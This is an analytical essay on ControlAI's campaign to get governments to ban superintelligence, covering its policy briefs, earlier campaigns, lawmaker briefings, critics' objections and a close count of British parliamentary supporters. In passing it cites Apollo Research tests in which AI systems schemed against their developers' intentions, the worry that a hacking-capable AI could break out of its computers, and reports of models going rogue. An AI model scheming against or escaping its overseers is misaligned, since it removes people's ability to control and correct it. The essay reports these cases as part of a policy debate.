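# ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan: briefing lawmakers to win a ban on superintelligence

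## What the plan asks for and how it differs from ControlAI's earlier campaigns

The Direct Institutional Plan is a campaign strategy for getting governments to outlaw the development of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain in 2023, published it in March 2025. The group goes directly to lawmakers and officials, tells them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asks them to take a public position. Any citizen or organisation can do the same without joining ControlAI.

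Superintelligence (ASI) means AI more capable than humans at essentially all mental work. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* defines it more demandingly, as systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". The fear is that people would lose control of such systems. In *Taking control*, an early ControlAI policy paper, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) traced the danger to scaling, the practice of building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque AI. They pointed out that Anthropic, one of the companies scaling AI, acknowledged that it did not know what safeguards its future systems would need.

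Leading researchers and the chief executives of the three main AI companies have also given this warning. In 2023 they signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI bases much of its case on those signatures.

The group formed in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Miotti, its founder and chief executive, was then also working at Conjecture, a London AI company. ControlAI's website named nobody at first, which drew complaints, and later listed Miotti as director.

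### Two steps and four laws

The plan's first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. ControlAI had done most of this work before it went public with the plan. Its main policy document, *A Narrow Path*, came out on 2 October 2024, a date preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*, an archived copy of the group's newsletter page. ControlAI then wrote shorter briefs for individual countries, with four measures that a national parliament could pass without waiting for anyone else:

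- A ban on deliberately developing superintelligence.
- A prohibition on dangerous abilities and on precursors of superintelligence, such as automated AI research and hacking. An AI that can do AI research might build its own stronger successors, and one that can hack might break out of the computers that hold it.
- A duty on companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden abilities.
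- A licensing system for advanced AI development.

The ban alone would catch only a company that admitted it was trying to build superintelligence. The other three measures are meant to cover a company that says it is building something else but reaches superintelligence anyway.

The duty to demonstrate safety first is the oldest idea on the list. Miotti and Wasil argued in 2023 that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, as it does in the nuclear industry. More drastically, they also proposed capping the computing power used to train any AI system worldwide at 10^24 operations, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT. Only an international laboratory run by governments could have exceeded the cap. The four national measures of 2025 include neither the cap nor the laboratory.

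The second step is to inform "every relevant person in the democratic process" and convince them to take a stance. ControlAI includes civil servants, ministers, journalists and civil society groups in this group, but it started with British lawmakers. More than 20 of them gave public support during a pilot of under three months. These lawmakers endorse ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is milder than the plan because it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems rather than a ban.

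National bans would not be enough, because a company could build superintelligence in a country without one. ControlAI therefore wants some countries to legislate first, then use their example and influence to press for a treaty. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* defines success as bans in countries across the world and an international agreement that enforces them. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, argues that treaties are the business of a country's executive branch, which seldom takes a bold position unprompted and mostly responds to what parliament is debating, what voters want, and what ministers hear from advisers and family. The campaign therefore has to influence all of these. The authors expect powerful countries to form the first coalition, so they prioritize the G7. That coalition would then win over reluctant states with a costly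 mixture of inducements and penalties.

The ban might not be permanent. Miotti has written that it is unclear whether humanity should one day try to develop superintelligence safely, under better institutions, but that an enforced global ban must come first.

ControlAI's *How to Help* directs British citizens to an online form that finds their member of parliament and helps them write an email. It asks organisations to identify the officials who matter for AI policy, including those in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then contact them, make the case and give them ControlAI's policy brief. An organisation that has contacted more than five officials can ask ControlAI for a call and advice. For people in countries where the group has no tailored brief, *How to Help* supplies a template email and a generic set of policies. Miotti and colleagues report that more than 30,000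 people have used the group's tools to send over 200,000 messages to lawmakers, most of them in the United States.

### Bletchley, Brussels and deepfakes

ControlAI ran three campaigns before the plan. The first aimed to keep the Bletchley summit from endorsing Responsible Scaling Policies, voluntary commitments under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it makes them more powerful and manages the risks by its own internal rules. Anthropic and the testing organisation ARC Evaluations had proposed such policies, and "responsible capabilities scaling" was on the summit's agenda. Miotti and Wasil objected that a company could keep scaling until somebody else proved its system dangerous, that nobody outside the company could enforce the policy, and that the company could set the policy aside if it thought a competitor was behaving worse.

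ControlAI used the methods of a press campaign. It commissioned a YouGov poll in which 74 per cent of Britons thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60 per cent favoured a global ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). It also sent a truck around Parliament Square with a screen showing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the bad outcome would be "lights out for all of us", and the safety researcher Paul Christiano giving his odds of disaster. The back of the truck carried a slogan against responsible scaling. One of Christiano's staff complained that the display looked like an attack on Christiano and that ControlAI should have got his consent. Others thought it was a fair use of his words.

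ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists four results: AI became front-page news in Britain, the prime minister avoided the term "responsible scaling" even when asked about it, the summit's communiqué endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies, and the prime minister gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk. The second and third are things that did not happen, and it is very hard to show who prevented them. ControlAI also writes that the major laboratories admit to a 10–25 per cent chance of AI "wiping out humanity". *Taking control* attributes that figure to one chief executive, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who was referring to a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which need not mean extinction.

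ControlAI next campaigned on the European Union's AI Act, which was then in its final negotiations. In November 2023 France, with support from Germany and Italy, opposed binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build their products. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* argues that exempting these models would leave the most powerful AI unregulated and small businesses with all the liability for faults in models they had not made.

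ControlAI commissioned another YouGov poll, this time in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models and more than 80 per cent wanted the companies that make AI models to be liable for damages. ControlAI also quoted an unnamed European Parliament official who called the French position a "declaration of war".

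The negotiators agreed in early December on an Act with special rules for the largest foundation models. ControlAI claims to have "defeated" the exemption, which did fail, but it is unclear how much ControlAI contributed. The poll came out little more than a week before the deal, and many others also opposed the exemption. Atomium, a European science and democracy organisation, had sent an open letter to the French, German and Italian leaders, AI experts had written to the German government, and the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) argued against the same proposal.

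The third campaign ran from December 2023 to June 2024 and was on a very different subject, deepfakes. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* defines these as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. ControlAI wanted a ban "across the supply chain", covering the companies behind the tools as well as the people who use them. It met politicians and officials, drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and assembled a coalition of organisations, most of which had no connection with AI risk. By its own count, 64 legislators from Westminster and the devolved parliaments endorsed the policy, and a motion in the Scottish Parliament supported ControlAI by name.

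### The dispute over the deepfake campaign

Some people who share ControlAI's worry about extinction objected to its deepfake campaign. The dispute became public after Gabriel Alfour (2026), who describes himself as the originator of the Direct Institutional Plan, mentioned the early campaigns in passing in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied that the deepfake campaign had been misleading. He thought ControlAI had greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, cherry-picked statistics, and tried to create a mood instead of making arguments. He also guessed that it had acted in bad faith. Without the danger of extinction, he wrote, heavily regulating AI because of deepfakes would obviously fail a cost-benefit test, so the real motive was probably to slow AI down.

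Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He quoted its web page on how anyone can make a deepfake from one photograph or a ten-second voice clip, and how people use deepfakes for sexual abuse material, fraud and harassment. He said these were arguments written for the general public, and that the full case was in the accompanying report. He asked Habryka how big a problem ControlAI had made deepfakes out to be, and in which passages.

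Alfour is more convincing on whether the campaign made arguments, since the claims he quoted are specific and anyone can check them. The charge about statistics is harder to judge because Habryka did not name a specific statistic. Alfour did not really answer the charge about motive. Miotti and colleagues later answered it in a footnote, saying that the campaign was a sincere effort, that they still think deepfakes need legislation, and that they have since decided to work only on extinction risk. A group can believe in a cause and also find it convenient, and Alfour's own history of the period is consistent with that.

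### What changed in 2025

According to Alfour, ControlAI began with short-lived campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", which dealt with extinction "but also many other things". Once it had raised money for a longer effort on superintelligence alone, the group first tried what he calls traditional methods. He says the results were unclear, and it was hard to know how much of what happened around ControlAI it had caused. He is describing the months after the three campaigns, but the same doubt applies to Bletchley and Brussels, and it fits poorly with the confident lists of achievements on the group's website.

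The earlier campaigns were time-limited. The Bletchley campaign lasted weeks. ControlAI dates it to November and December 2023, although its poll was out in October and the summit opened on 1 November. The EU campaign ended when the negotiators reached a deal, and the deepfake campaign lasted about six months. The plan has no end date and has run since March 2025. It also has a single subject, whereas the group had previously moved from scaling policies to product liability to deepfakes in under a year.

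ControlAI's audience changed more gradually. In 2023 it tried to influence a few heads of government and their negotiators, largely through newspapers and polls. It began meeting ordinary legislators during the deepfake campaign. The plan extends those meetings, in principle, to every lawmaker in every country, with volunteers doing part of the work.

ControlAI spoke openly about extinction before the plan. The first sentence of the 2023 policy paper is about extinction risk, and so was the truck. ControlAI's summaries of its next two campaigns, on the AI Act and on deepfakes, do not mention extinction. When a critic accused the leadership of deliberately blurring extinction with other risks, Miotti replied with a list of public statements going back to 2023. The list has no dated entries between October 2023 and October 2024, roughly the period of those two campaigns. He offered the statements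 only as examples, so the gap does not prove that ControlAI was silent about extinction, but it is consistent with the summaries.

The plan's progress is also much easier to measure. Miotti and colleagues describe breaking a distant goal into intermediate ones that they can track with numbers, as a company tracks its customers from first contact to sale. The stages in this plan are a meeting with a lawmaker and then a signature. A signature that follows a meeting is far easier to trace to ControlAI than a clause in a European law, though it is also a much smaller achievement. ControlAI had already counted signatures in its deepfake campaign, which collected 64, so it knew how to get dozens of British legislators to sign something well before it asked them about superintelligence.

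## The case for telling every lawmaker directly, and the case for smaller steps

ControlAI counts signatures because it thinks governments have neglected superintelligence mainly out of ignorance. Miotti (2026) calls this the awareness gap in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. He writes that almost nobody was telling lawmakers directly about the extinction risk when the group started, and that countries will not commit money or diplomatic leverage to addressing a danger their leaders have barely heard of.

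A ban would slow down general-purpose AI, and the countries enforcing it would give up economic and military advantages. Miotti and colleagues want pressure from many sides because a government can ignore a small faction that asks for this. They also think people have to want the ban because of extinction specifically, because someone who only dislikes AI, or finds it vaguely frightening, will accept a half-measure once they see what a ban would sacrifice. Their cautionary example is the environmental movement, which in their view took in so many other causes that it ended up opposing nuclear power. ControlAI applies this rule strictly in the United States, where it declines to support moratoriums on AI data centres because they do not deal with extinction.

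The group thinks it has a large advantage over American campaigns on abortion or marijuana, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars because two sides with opposed interests spend against each other. Miotti and colleagues expect much less opposition to a ban on superintelligence, since extinction would kill people of every party and country, and hardly anyone who had thought about the risk would take it. This advantage depends on people accepting that the danger is real.

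### Four tests for a plan

ControlAI holds that a good plan is strategic, public, scalable and democratic. It drew up these criteria while designing its own plan, so it is unsurprising that the plan meets them. The criteria are more informative about what ControlAI thinks is wrong with other people's plans.

A strategic plan is one that would solve the whole problem if it worked. ControlAI's example of a plan that isn't strategic comes from METR, the successor to ARC Evaluations, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. As ControlAI describes it, METR develops and improves tests until it catches a system doing something very dangerous, then tells a government or a company, which is supposed to take some unspecified action. ControlAI objects that nothing stops the company from ignoring the report. It makes the same complaint about interpretability research, which tries to understand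 what happens inside AI systems, and about writing more papers on AI governance.

A test result cannot stop anybody, but ControlAI also leaves the hardest part, negotiating and enforcing a ban, to others. Miotti and colleagues write that this is not the work of a single non-profit. ControlAI can fairly claim that it tells governments which action it wants. METR's defenders could answer that testers and campaigners can divide the work, so no group needs a complete plan of its own. ControlAI worries that nobody does the hard part when every group reasons this way.

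Anybody can read a public plan, and the people behind it are open about what they believe. ControlAI accuses many people who fear extinction of discussing it among themselves for over a decade while playing it down to governments and the public. It names Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 technical paper on AI accidents that they co-wrote, doesn't mention extinction, though both had talked about it elsewhere. The example is old, and by 2023 Amodei had signed the extinction statement and ControlAI had displayed Christiano's estimate of the odds of disaster on its truck.

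There is better evidence that AI companies still soften the message. Miotti and colleagues report that Anthropic's head of growth said the company had adjusted its communications to seem "less over the top". They also recall a US senator asking Sam Altman whether he had jobs in mind when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman talked about employment without correcting the senator.

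A scalable plan improves as more people and money go into it. ControlAI thinks that placing trusted people in powerful jobs doesn't scale, because there are few such jobs, allies compete for them, and secrecy keeps newcomers out. Miotti and colleagues also contrast briefings with one-off successes such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that they admire. They point out that "you can't publish a book every week", whereas junior staff can give the same briefing hundreds of times. The later stages may not scale in the same way, because a treaty needs a few powerful governments to agree, and more briefings may not bring that about.

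ControlAI aims the charge of being undemocratic mainly at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to ControlAI, Open Philanthropy expected superintelligence soon and set out to make sure that "responsible" people built it. ControlAI says that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in exchange for a board seat for its own leader, Holden Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky later helped to found Anthropic, where he now works and his wife is president. ControlAI also objects to more than $80 million in funding for CSET, a think tank that had several fellows who later joined the Department of Commerce, and to a grant that founded the Horizon Institute, which pays for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. ControlAI thinks this let Open Philanthropy's leaders decide who was trustworthy and gave citizens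 no say.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes the grants differently, as support for research and for "practice and influence", covering laws and public institutions as well as companies. So the funder was open about seeking influence, and ControlAI's evidence for the supposed plan includes a post that Karnofsky published. Paying for advisers is also fairly ordinary in Washington, and elected officials can ignore the advice. The OpenAI board seat is a better example for ControlAI, because it gave a private donor a say in how a company developed the technology, and voters had no comparable say.

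### Attention before persuasion

Alfour reduces ControlAI's method to four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets attention through advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians. It then informs the politicians in person and finally asks each of them to do something within their power. In February 2026 he wrote that persuasion is "literally the easiest step", and that ControlAI more or less skips it. By persuasion he means getting people to care, and lawmakers already care about staying alive. Most of them had never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk.

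He thinks other policy groups have misjudged what makes the work difficult. They worry about respectability and the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can voice without seeming extreme. Before the plan began, he says, many experts told ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction and should talk about current issues instead. The "Spectre" of his essay's title is a tendency in the AI safety community to keep finding respectable alternatives to talking plainly about extinction. For example, a philanthropist can fund evaluations, an engineer can join an AI company's safety team, and a policy specialist can work at a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to policymakers.

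Alfour grants that each of these choices is defensible on its own but objects to the pattern. The argument's weakness is that the pattern would look the same whether people were avoiding the subject or had good reasons to work on something else.

The claim about lawmakers' ignorance is better supported. In May 2025 Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reported on the meetings she had held as a ControlAI policy adviser since late 2024. She judged that 80–85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. She blamed a lack of capacity. An MP typically has three to five staff, many busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

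Her figure is about familiarity with AI in general, not with the warnings specifically. Miotti and colleagues address the warnings directly, reporting that most lawmakers in over 300 meetings had not heard of the 2023 extinction statement. Both claims are campaigners' impressions of people who agreed to meet them. Awareness may be growing in the United States. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April where discussion turned "toward the existential". The members also worried about chatbots handling government data, AI-made pornography of real people, and a military AI refusing to take lethal action. This is roughly the diffuse unease that Miotti and colleagues consider insufficient.

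### From cold email to introduction

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. This was slow, so she emailed people cold, and more of them accepted than she had expected. When people did not answer, she kept writing to them. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. Before meetings, she searched Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for what the person had said about AI.

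Meetings lasted 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. She opened by putting the 2023 statement on the table, with its list of signatories. If she had opened by saying that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would have asked how, and she did not think a policy adviser from a campaign group had the standing to make that case alone. While the lawmaker read down the page, sometimes remarking on finding Bill Gates there, she explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and pointed out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Then she asked what could be worrying these people so much.

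She began by explaining how companies make AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns from large amounts of data, and its developers cannot tell how it works by looking at the result. She summed this up as "AI is grown, not built", a phrase a lawmaker could repeat to a constituent. She then discussed systems that act by themselves and losing control of them, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report and a speech in which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called such a loss catastrophic. As an example, she gave tests by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which AI systems schemed to get around what their developers intended.

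The comparison with other dangerous industries came next. An engineer has to show that a bridge will bear several times its expected load, and a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. If AI is comparably dangerous, its makers should meet a comparable standard. García Martínez notes that an opponent must either call the existing standards excessive or deny that AI is comparably dangerous. The comparison is a good argument for licensing and for putting the burden of proof on companies. It does not by itself support a ban, because bridges and medicines are allowed once they meet the standard. To justify a ban, she would also need to show that no company can make superintelligence safe enough to pass.

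She brought press cuttings, which lawmakers often asked to keep. She also brought a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Finally, she asked lawmakers to publicly support the campaign statement, and about one in three did. She also asked them to name a colleague who might be interested, and to introduce her if that colleague was hard to reach.

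Some lawmakers suspected that company bosses were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, although sincere people can still be wrong. Other lawmakers were defeatist, asking how the state could deal with superintelligence when it had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. She replied that this was why it had to act now, before anyone releases a technology that nobody can uninvent. Her reply addresses timing but does little to resolve the doubt about the state's competence.

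She describes one parliamentarian who was sure that a company's board would stop an unacceptable system, because "that is what boards are for". She suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. For that kind of doubt, she suggests giving a real example of AI behaving worryingly.

García Martínez's briefings still seem to have involved persuasion. She chose the order of the evidence with care, tried new arguments on staffers first, and noticed when a lawmaker wrote something down. A reader pointed out in a comment on Alfour's essay that persuading someone usually means convincing them that something is true, which comes after telling them about it. By that definition, García Martínez spent most of her 45 minutes on persuasion. Alfour's claim is more believable in his narrower sense, that people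 who accept the risk don't need to be persuaded to care about it.

### What smaller steps might achieve

The main critic of Alfour's essay on LessWrong was glad that ControlAI had dropped deepfakes, and did not defend the advice to stick to current issues. He defended more support for the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, along with better evaluations and technical work "aimed at catching AIs red-handed". He thought it was still an open question whether this or a campaign for an immediate moratorium would do more good. He argued that Alfour had to show that the moratorium campaign worked better if he wanted to say that people who chose the other approach were under the influence of a Spectre.

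The critic's programme has much in its favour. Evaluations produce evidence, and ControlAI uses it. García Martínez recommends Apollo's results to other campaigners, and the critic found that Ben Lake, an MP on ControlAI's list of supporters, had discussed Apollo's experiments at length in a speech. Another reader argued that years of technical work had made it easier to talk to politicians, because campaigners can now show what researchers tried and how it failed. Without that work, a company could say that nobody had looked properly.

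A government would also need testers to enforce the laws ControlAI itself proposes, because somebody has to judge whether a company's demonstration of safety is good enough. ControlAI complains of an "astounding lack of reliability" in even basic evaluations. If that is right, a regulator would struggle to tell a sound demonstration from a bad one. ControlAI could consistently answer that a company that cannot prove its system is safe should not run it, but an official would still need enough expertise to reject a clever submission that falls short.

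Smaller rules can also respond to events. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* describes an American proposal, backed by Representative Ted Lieu, that would make AI companies report failures to the government and set up official responses ranging from a slowdown to a full shutdown. A politician can support this without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Miotti and colleagues consider this a defect, because they think such support leads to weak, unfocused policies that leave superintelligence legal. But a government with reporting rules and the power to shut systems down would be better placed to enforce a ban later. Partial laws might also make politicians less willing to pass one. Neither side has produced much evidence on which effect is more likely.

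In practice the two camps are closer than they appear in the argument on LessWrong. ControlAI's campaign statement is itself a smaller step than a ban. Alfour told another commenter that he wants a sequence of public political acts, each harder and more important than the one before. ControlAI differs from the other camp in announcing that the sequence is meant to end in a ban.

Alfour answered the demand for proof by saying that he had not written an impact report and had only wanted to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians could bear to hear. He has a case on that narrower point, since García Martínez was also told at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording, and many did. The critic was right that this does not show that briefing lawmakers does more good than testing AI systems, but he offered no comparison in favour of testing either.

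### China, lobbyists and the fear of a race

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of winning a ban at about 10 per cent with $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent with $500 million. Their essay was first titled *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* on LessWrong, but they changed the title after readers objected that the only support for the number was a footnote calling it mostly gut feeling. One co-author explained that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar numbers. The two share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right. The figures are best read as a measure of the group's optimism.

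A more serious objection was that awareness could backfire. One reader noted that Elon Musk's early worries about AI had led him to help start OpenAI, and predicted that politicians who really understood the danger would see superintelligence as a weapon and race to get it. An author answered that starting companies is what entrepreneurs do, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which favours caution. He added that superintelligence would not empower whoever built it, because they would lose control of it. This did not persuade the reader, and another pointed out that governments had been very good at creating atomic weapons.

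The author's last point matters most. A government that believes AI is powerful has a strong reason to race unless it also accepts this point. That supports ControlAI's insistence on talking about extinction rather than AI risk in general, but it also means that a briefing could do harm if it convinces a lawmaker only that AI is powerful. A supporter of the plan talked to two state-level American politicians and found one sensible and the other worried about whether the United States would win the AI race.

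China comes up for the same reason. A reader of the briefing account asked why it never mentioned China, since American policymakers may feel they have to choose between slowing down for safety and staying ahead. Its author replied that China does come up in meetings, and that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. The reply didn't address what to do if China carries on. Miotti and colleagues give two possibilities in a footnote: China decides that joining a ban is in its own interest, or the countries behind the ban are powerful enough to deter it. Deterrence would require pressure that briefings can't supply, and almost certainly American participation. One otherwise friendly reader thought the whole effort was "US-led or bust", because Congress mostly scoffs at European AI law. Miotti and colleagues still think two or three determined middle-sized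 countries could get a treaty started.

Readers also asked whether the odds allowed for AI companies fighting back. Miotti said they did, and that the companies were already spending heavily. Washington lobbyists took in nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and a political fund opposed to AI regulation had raised more than $125 million. A co-author argued that ControlAI could grow a hundredfold and the industry could not. That may be right, but these sums make it hard to believe that a ban would meet little organised opposition. Even a company that doesn't favour extinction can oppose a ban by telling lawmakers that the risk is small or that a rival will build superintelligence first.

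### Honesty as a duty

Most of these disagreements are about facts. Time and better evidence could show whether informed governments hold back or race, and whether partial rules lead to stronger ones. Alfour also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the answers. He thinks people who work in AI policy and believe in the extinction risk are being dishonest if they don't make that belief abundantly clear, and that this is wrong even if it gets results. He wrote that if the AI Security Institute's staff care mainly about extinction, it is bad that the institute's report on AI trends doesn't mention it. He thought his critic was excusing such silence because of its supposed benefits, and told the critic that the essay was mostly for people who value honesty in itself.

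The critic had defended evaluations and government institutes, not concealment, and a person can work on either while saying openly that AI might kill everyone. The duty as Alfour states it also applies only to people who hold that belief. A tester who thinks extinction unlikely conceals nothing by not mentioning it, and an official report is not usually the place for private fears. The appeal to honesty is therefore a strong objection to the experts who advised ControlAI to talk about something else, if they privately shared its fears, but it gives an honest person no particular reason to campaign for a ban instead of building better tests.

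## How many parliamentarians back the campaign, and what that number shows

By May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's campaign statement. ControlAI uses these signatures as evidence that politicians can bear to hear about extinction. The statement is milder than most descriptions of it suggest.

### What supporters sign

ControlAI's statement has four sentences. The first attributes the central claim of the 2023 extinction statement to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. Because they did make that claim, a parliamentarian can accept this sentence without personally expecting AI to kill anyone. The second states that specialised AI, such as tools for science and medicine, helps growth, innovation and public services.

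The third sentence is the boldest: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Signers assert this in their own names, with no "might" or "could". They do not have to say whether anyone should be allowed to build such a system. In the last sentence, they ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep it.

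Binding regulation could mean a ban, but it could also mean a licensing scheme or compulsory testing, so someone who opposes a ban could sign in good conscience. Yet supporters can easily seem to be backing a ban. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI calls for prohibiting superintelligence and links to its supporters just below. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records Lord Clement-Jones, himself a supporter, telling the House of Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign. He then listed its proposals, starting with a ban. A listener could have concluded that all of those parliamentarians wanted one.

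Some of the campaign's supporters have also called for a ban. A Labour supporter wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that they had also signed an open letter for an international prohibition. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers later signed a letter asking the prime minister to back a ban. John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler signed that letter and are also on ControlAI's list.

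Other supporters seem to want something different. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a peer on the list, is leading the campaign in Parliament. She told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". Those goals are compatible with the statement but far from the plan's first measure.

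### The count so far

ControlAI has published running totals since it launched the plan, and journalists and allies have repeated them. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* covered the hundredth signature. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed count.

| Date | Reported UK supporters | Source |
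|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | more than 20 | ControlAI |
| May 2025 | about one in three of 84 briefed, or roughly 28 | García Martínez |
| November 2025 | 85+ | ControlAI |
| December 2025 | 100+ | California Insider |
| January 2026 | 110+ | Miotti |
| February 2026 | 112 | Alfour |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 (93 at Westminster, 32 in devolved legislatures) | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | more than 125 | Ahmed |
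| August 2026 | over 125 | ControlAI |

One copy of ControlAI's public list of supporters has 120 different people on it: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. One MP, Kim Johnson, appears twice. lgonza describes the 93 Westminster supporters as almost equally split between the two Houses, which would make 46 or 47 MPs. On either count, about 7 per cent of the 650 MPs have signed.

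lgonza puts the share of all British parliamentarians at about 8.9 per cent. That is too high. It implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, whereas the 125 also include devolved members. With the devolved legislatures in the total, the share is nearer 7 per cent.

Growth was fastest in the second half of 2025, when ControlAI was adding around ten supporters a month. It added only 13 between February and May 2026, and few if any over the summer. Alfour predicted in February that things would "only snowball from here". The published totals do not show that, although "125+" could include a few more names, and ControlAI may have been working on harder requests such as the letter about a ban. Some supporters may also have left office, since 25 of the 32 devolved members sat in the Scottish or Welsh parliament, and both held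 elections two days after lgonza's count.

Miotti's impact report, which covers December 2024 to January 2026, shows some of the effort behind the signatures. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff. It says its work led to 18 media pieces. It also made 14 videos with online creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. Constituents used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers.

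That last figure combines Britain and the United States. British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, according to lgonza, who estimates that these alone produced five to ten supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails cost ControlAI very little and may make MPs readier to accept a meeting, but they account for only a small part of the total.

### Meetings and signatures

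ControlAI also reports how often its briefings succeed. García Martínez put the rate at about one in three in May 2025. Miotti put it at about one in two for the period to January 2026, and lgonza put it at 48.5 per cent.

Dividing 125 supporters by the 160 or so meetings that lgonza reports gives 78 per cent, much higher than 48.5 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide to what a briefing achieves, because it covers only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI. It leaves out those who signed by email without a meeting and those who signed in person before their meeting started.

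These figures imply that many supporters signed without a briefing. If all 160 meetings had been with different lawmakers who had not yet signed, a 48.5 per cent success rate would have produced 78 of the 125 supporters, and the other 47 must have signed some other way. The number who signed without a briefing is probably higher than 47, because the 160 meetings include one with the prime minister's office and perhaps some with existing supporters.

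Constituents' emails account for at most ten of those 47. The rest may have answered ControlAI's own cold emails or signed on a colleague's recommendation, but neither Miotti nor lgonza gives a breakdown. lgonza writes that the signatories "came from 160+ meetings", which is hard to reconcile with the conversion rate.

Between May 2025 and February 2026, the number of supporters rose by about 84, while the number of lawmakers briefed rose by about 66, from 84 to just over 150. Some of the new supporters may have had a briefing in the spring and taken months to decide. It is unclear whether the conversion rate includes such late signatures.

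If a third or more of its supporters signed without a briefing, ControlAI gained those signatures with little effort. But they are weaker evidence that the signers understand the risk, because a lawmaker who agrees to a short statement by email has not spent 45 minutes asking how AI could cause extinction.

The conversion rate also doesn't measure how likely a typical MP is to sign, because ControlAI wrote to every lawmaker but briefed only those who accepted. A reader of Alfour's essay asked whether ten times the money could bring in 350 of the 650 MPs. If every MP took a briefing and the rate held, about 315 would sign, just short of a majority. The rate would probably fall as ControlAI reached MPs who had ignored its emails, and ministers cannot easily sign a public appeal to their own government.

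### Thirty-five MPs and a motion about chatbots

Alfour's main critic on LessWrong, whom another reader calls David, was unimpressed by the number of MPs. He counted about 35 among the 112 supporters in February 2026, picked five of them at random, and searched for what they had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments about deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, or the effect of data centres on the climate. He guessed that no MP had AI takeover among their top five issues.

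For comparison, he pointed to an early day motion calling for restrictions on AI chatbots that could harm people's mental health, which 33 MPs had signed. MPs sign early day motions to register an opinion, and the Commons hardly ever debates them. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence chatbots* (2026) lists the signature dates, which show that the motion reached 33 signatures in only nine days. Six more MPs signed later.

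Other appeals about AI have done about as well. Forty MPs signed a June motion, UK Parliament's *Risk of AI chatbots to children* (2026). A letter to the technology secretary about Grok's images got 48 signatures, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery* (2026). Several dozen signatures is evidently normal for an appeal about AI.

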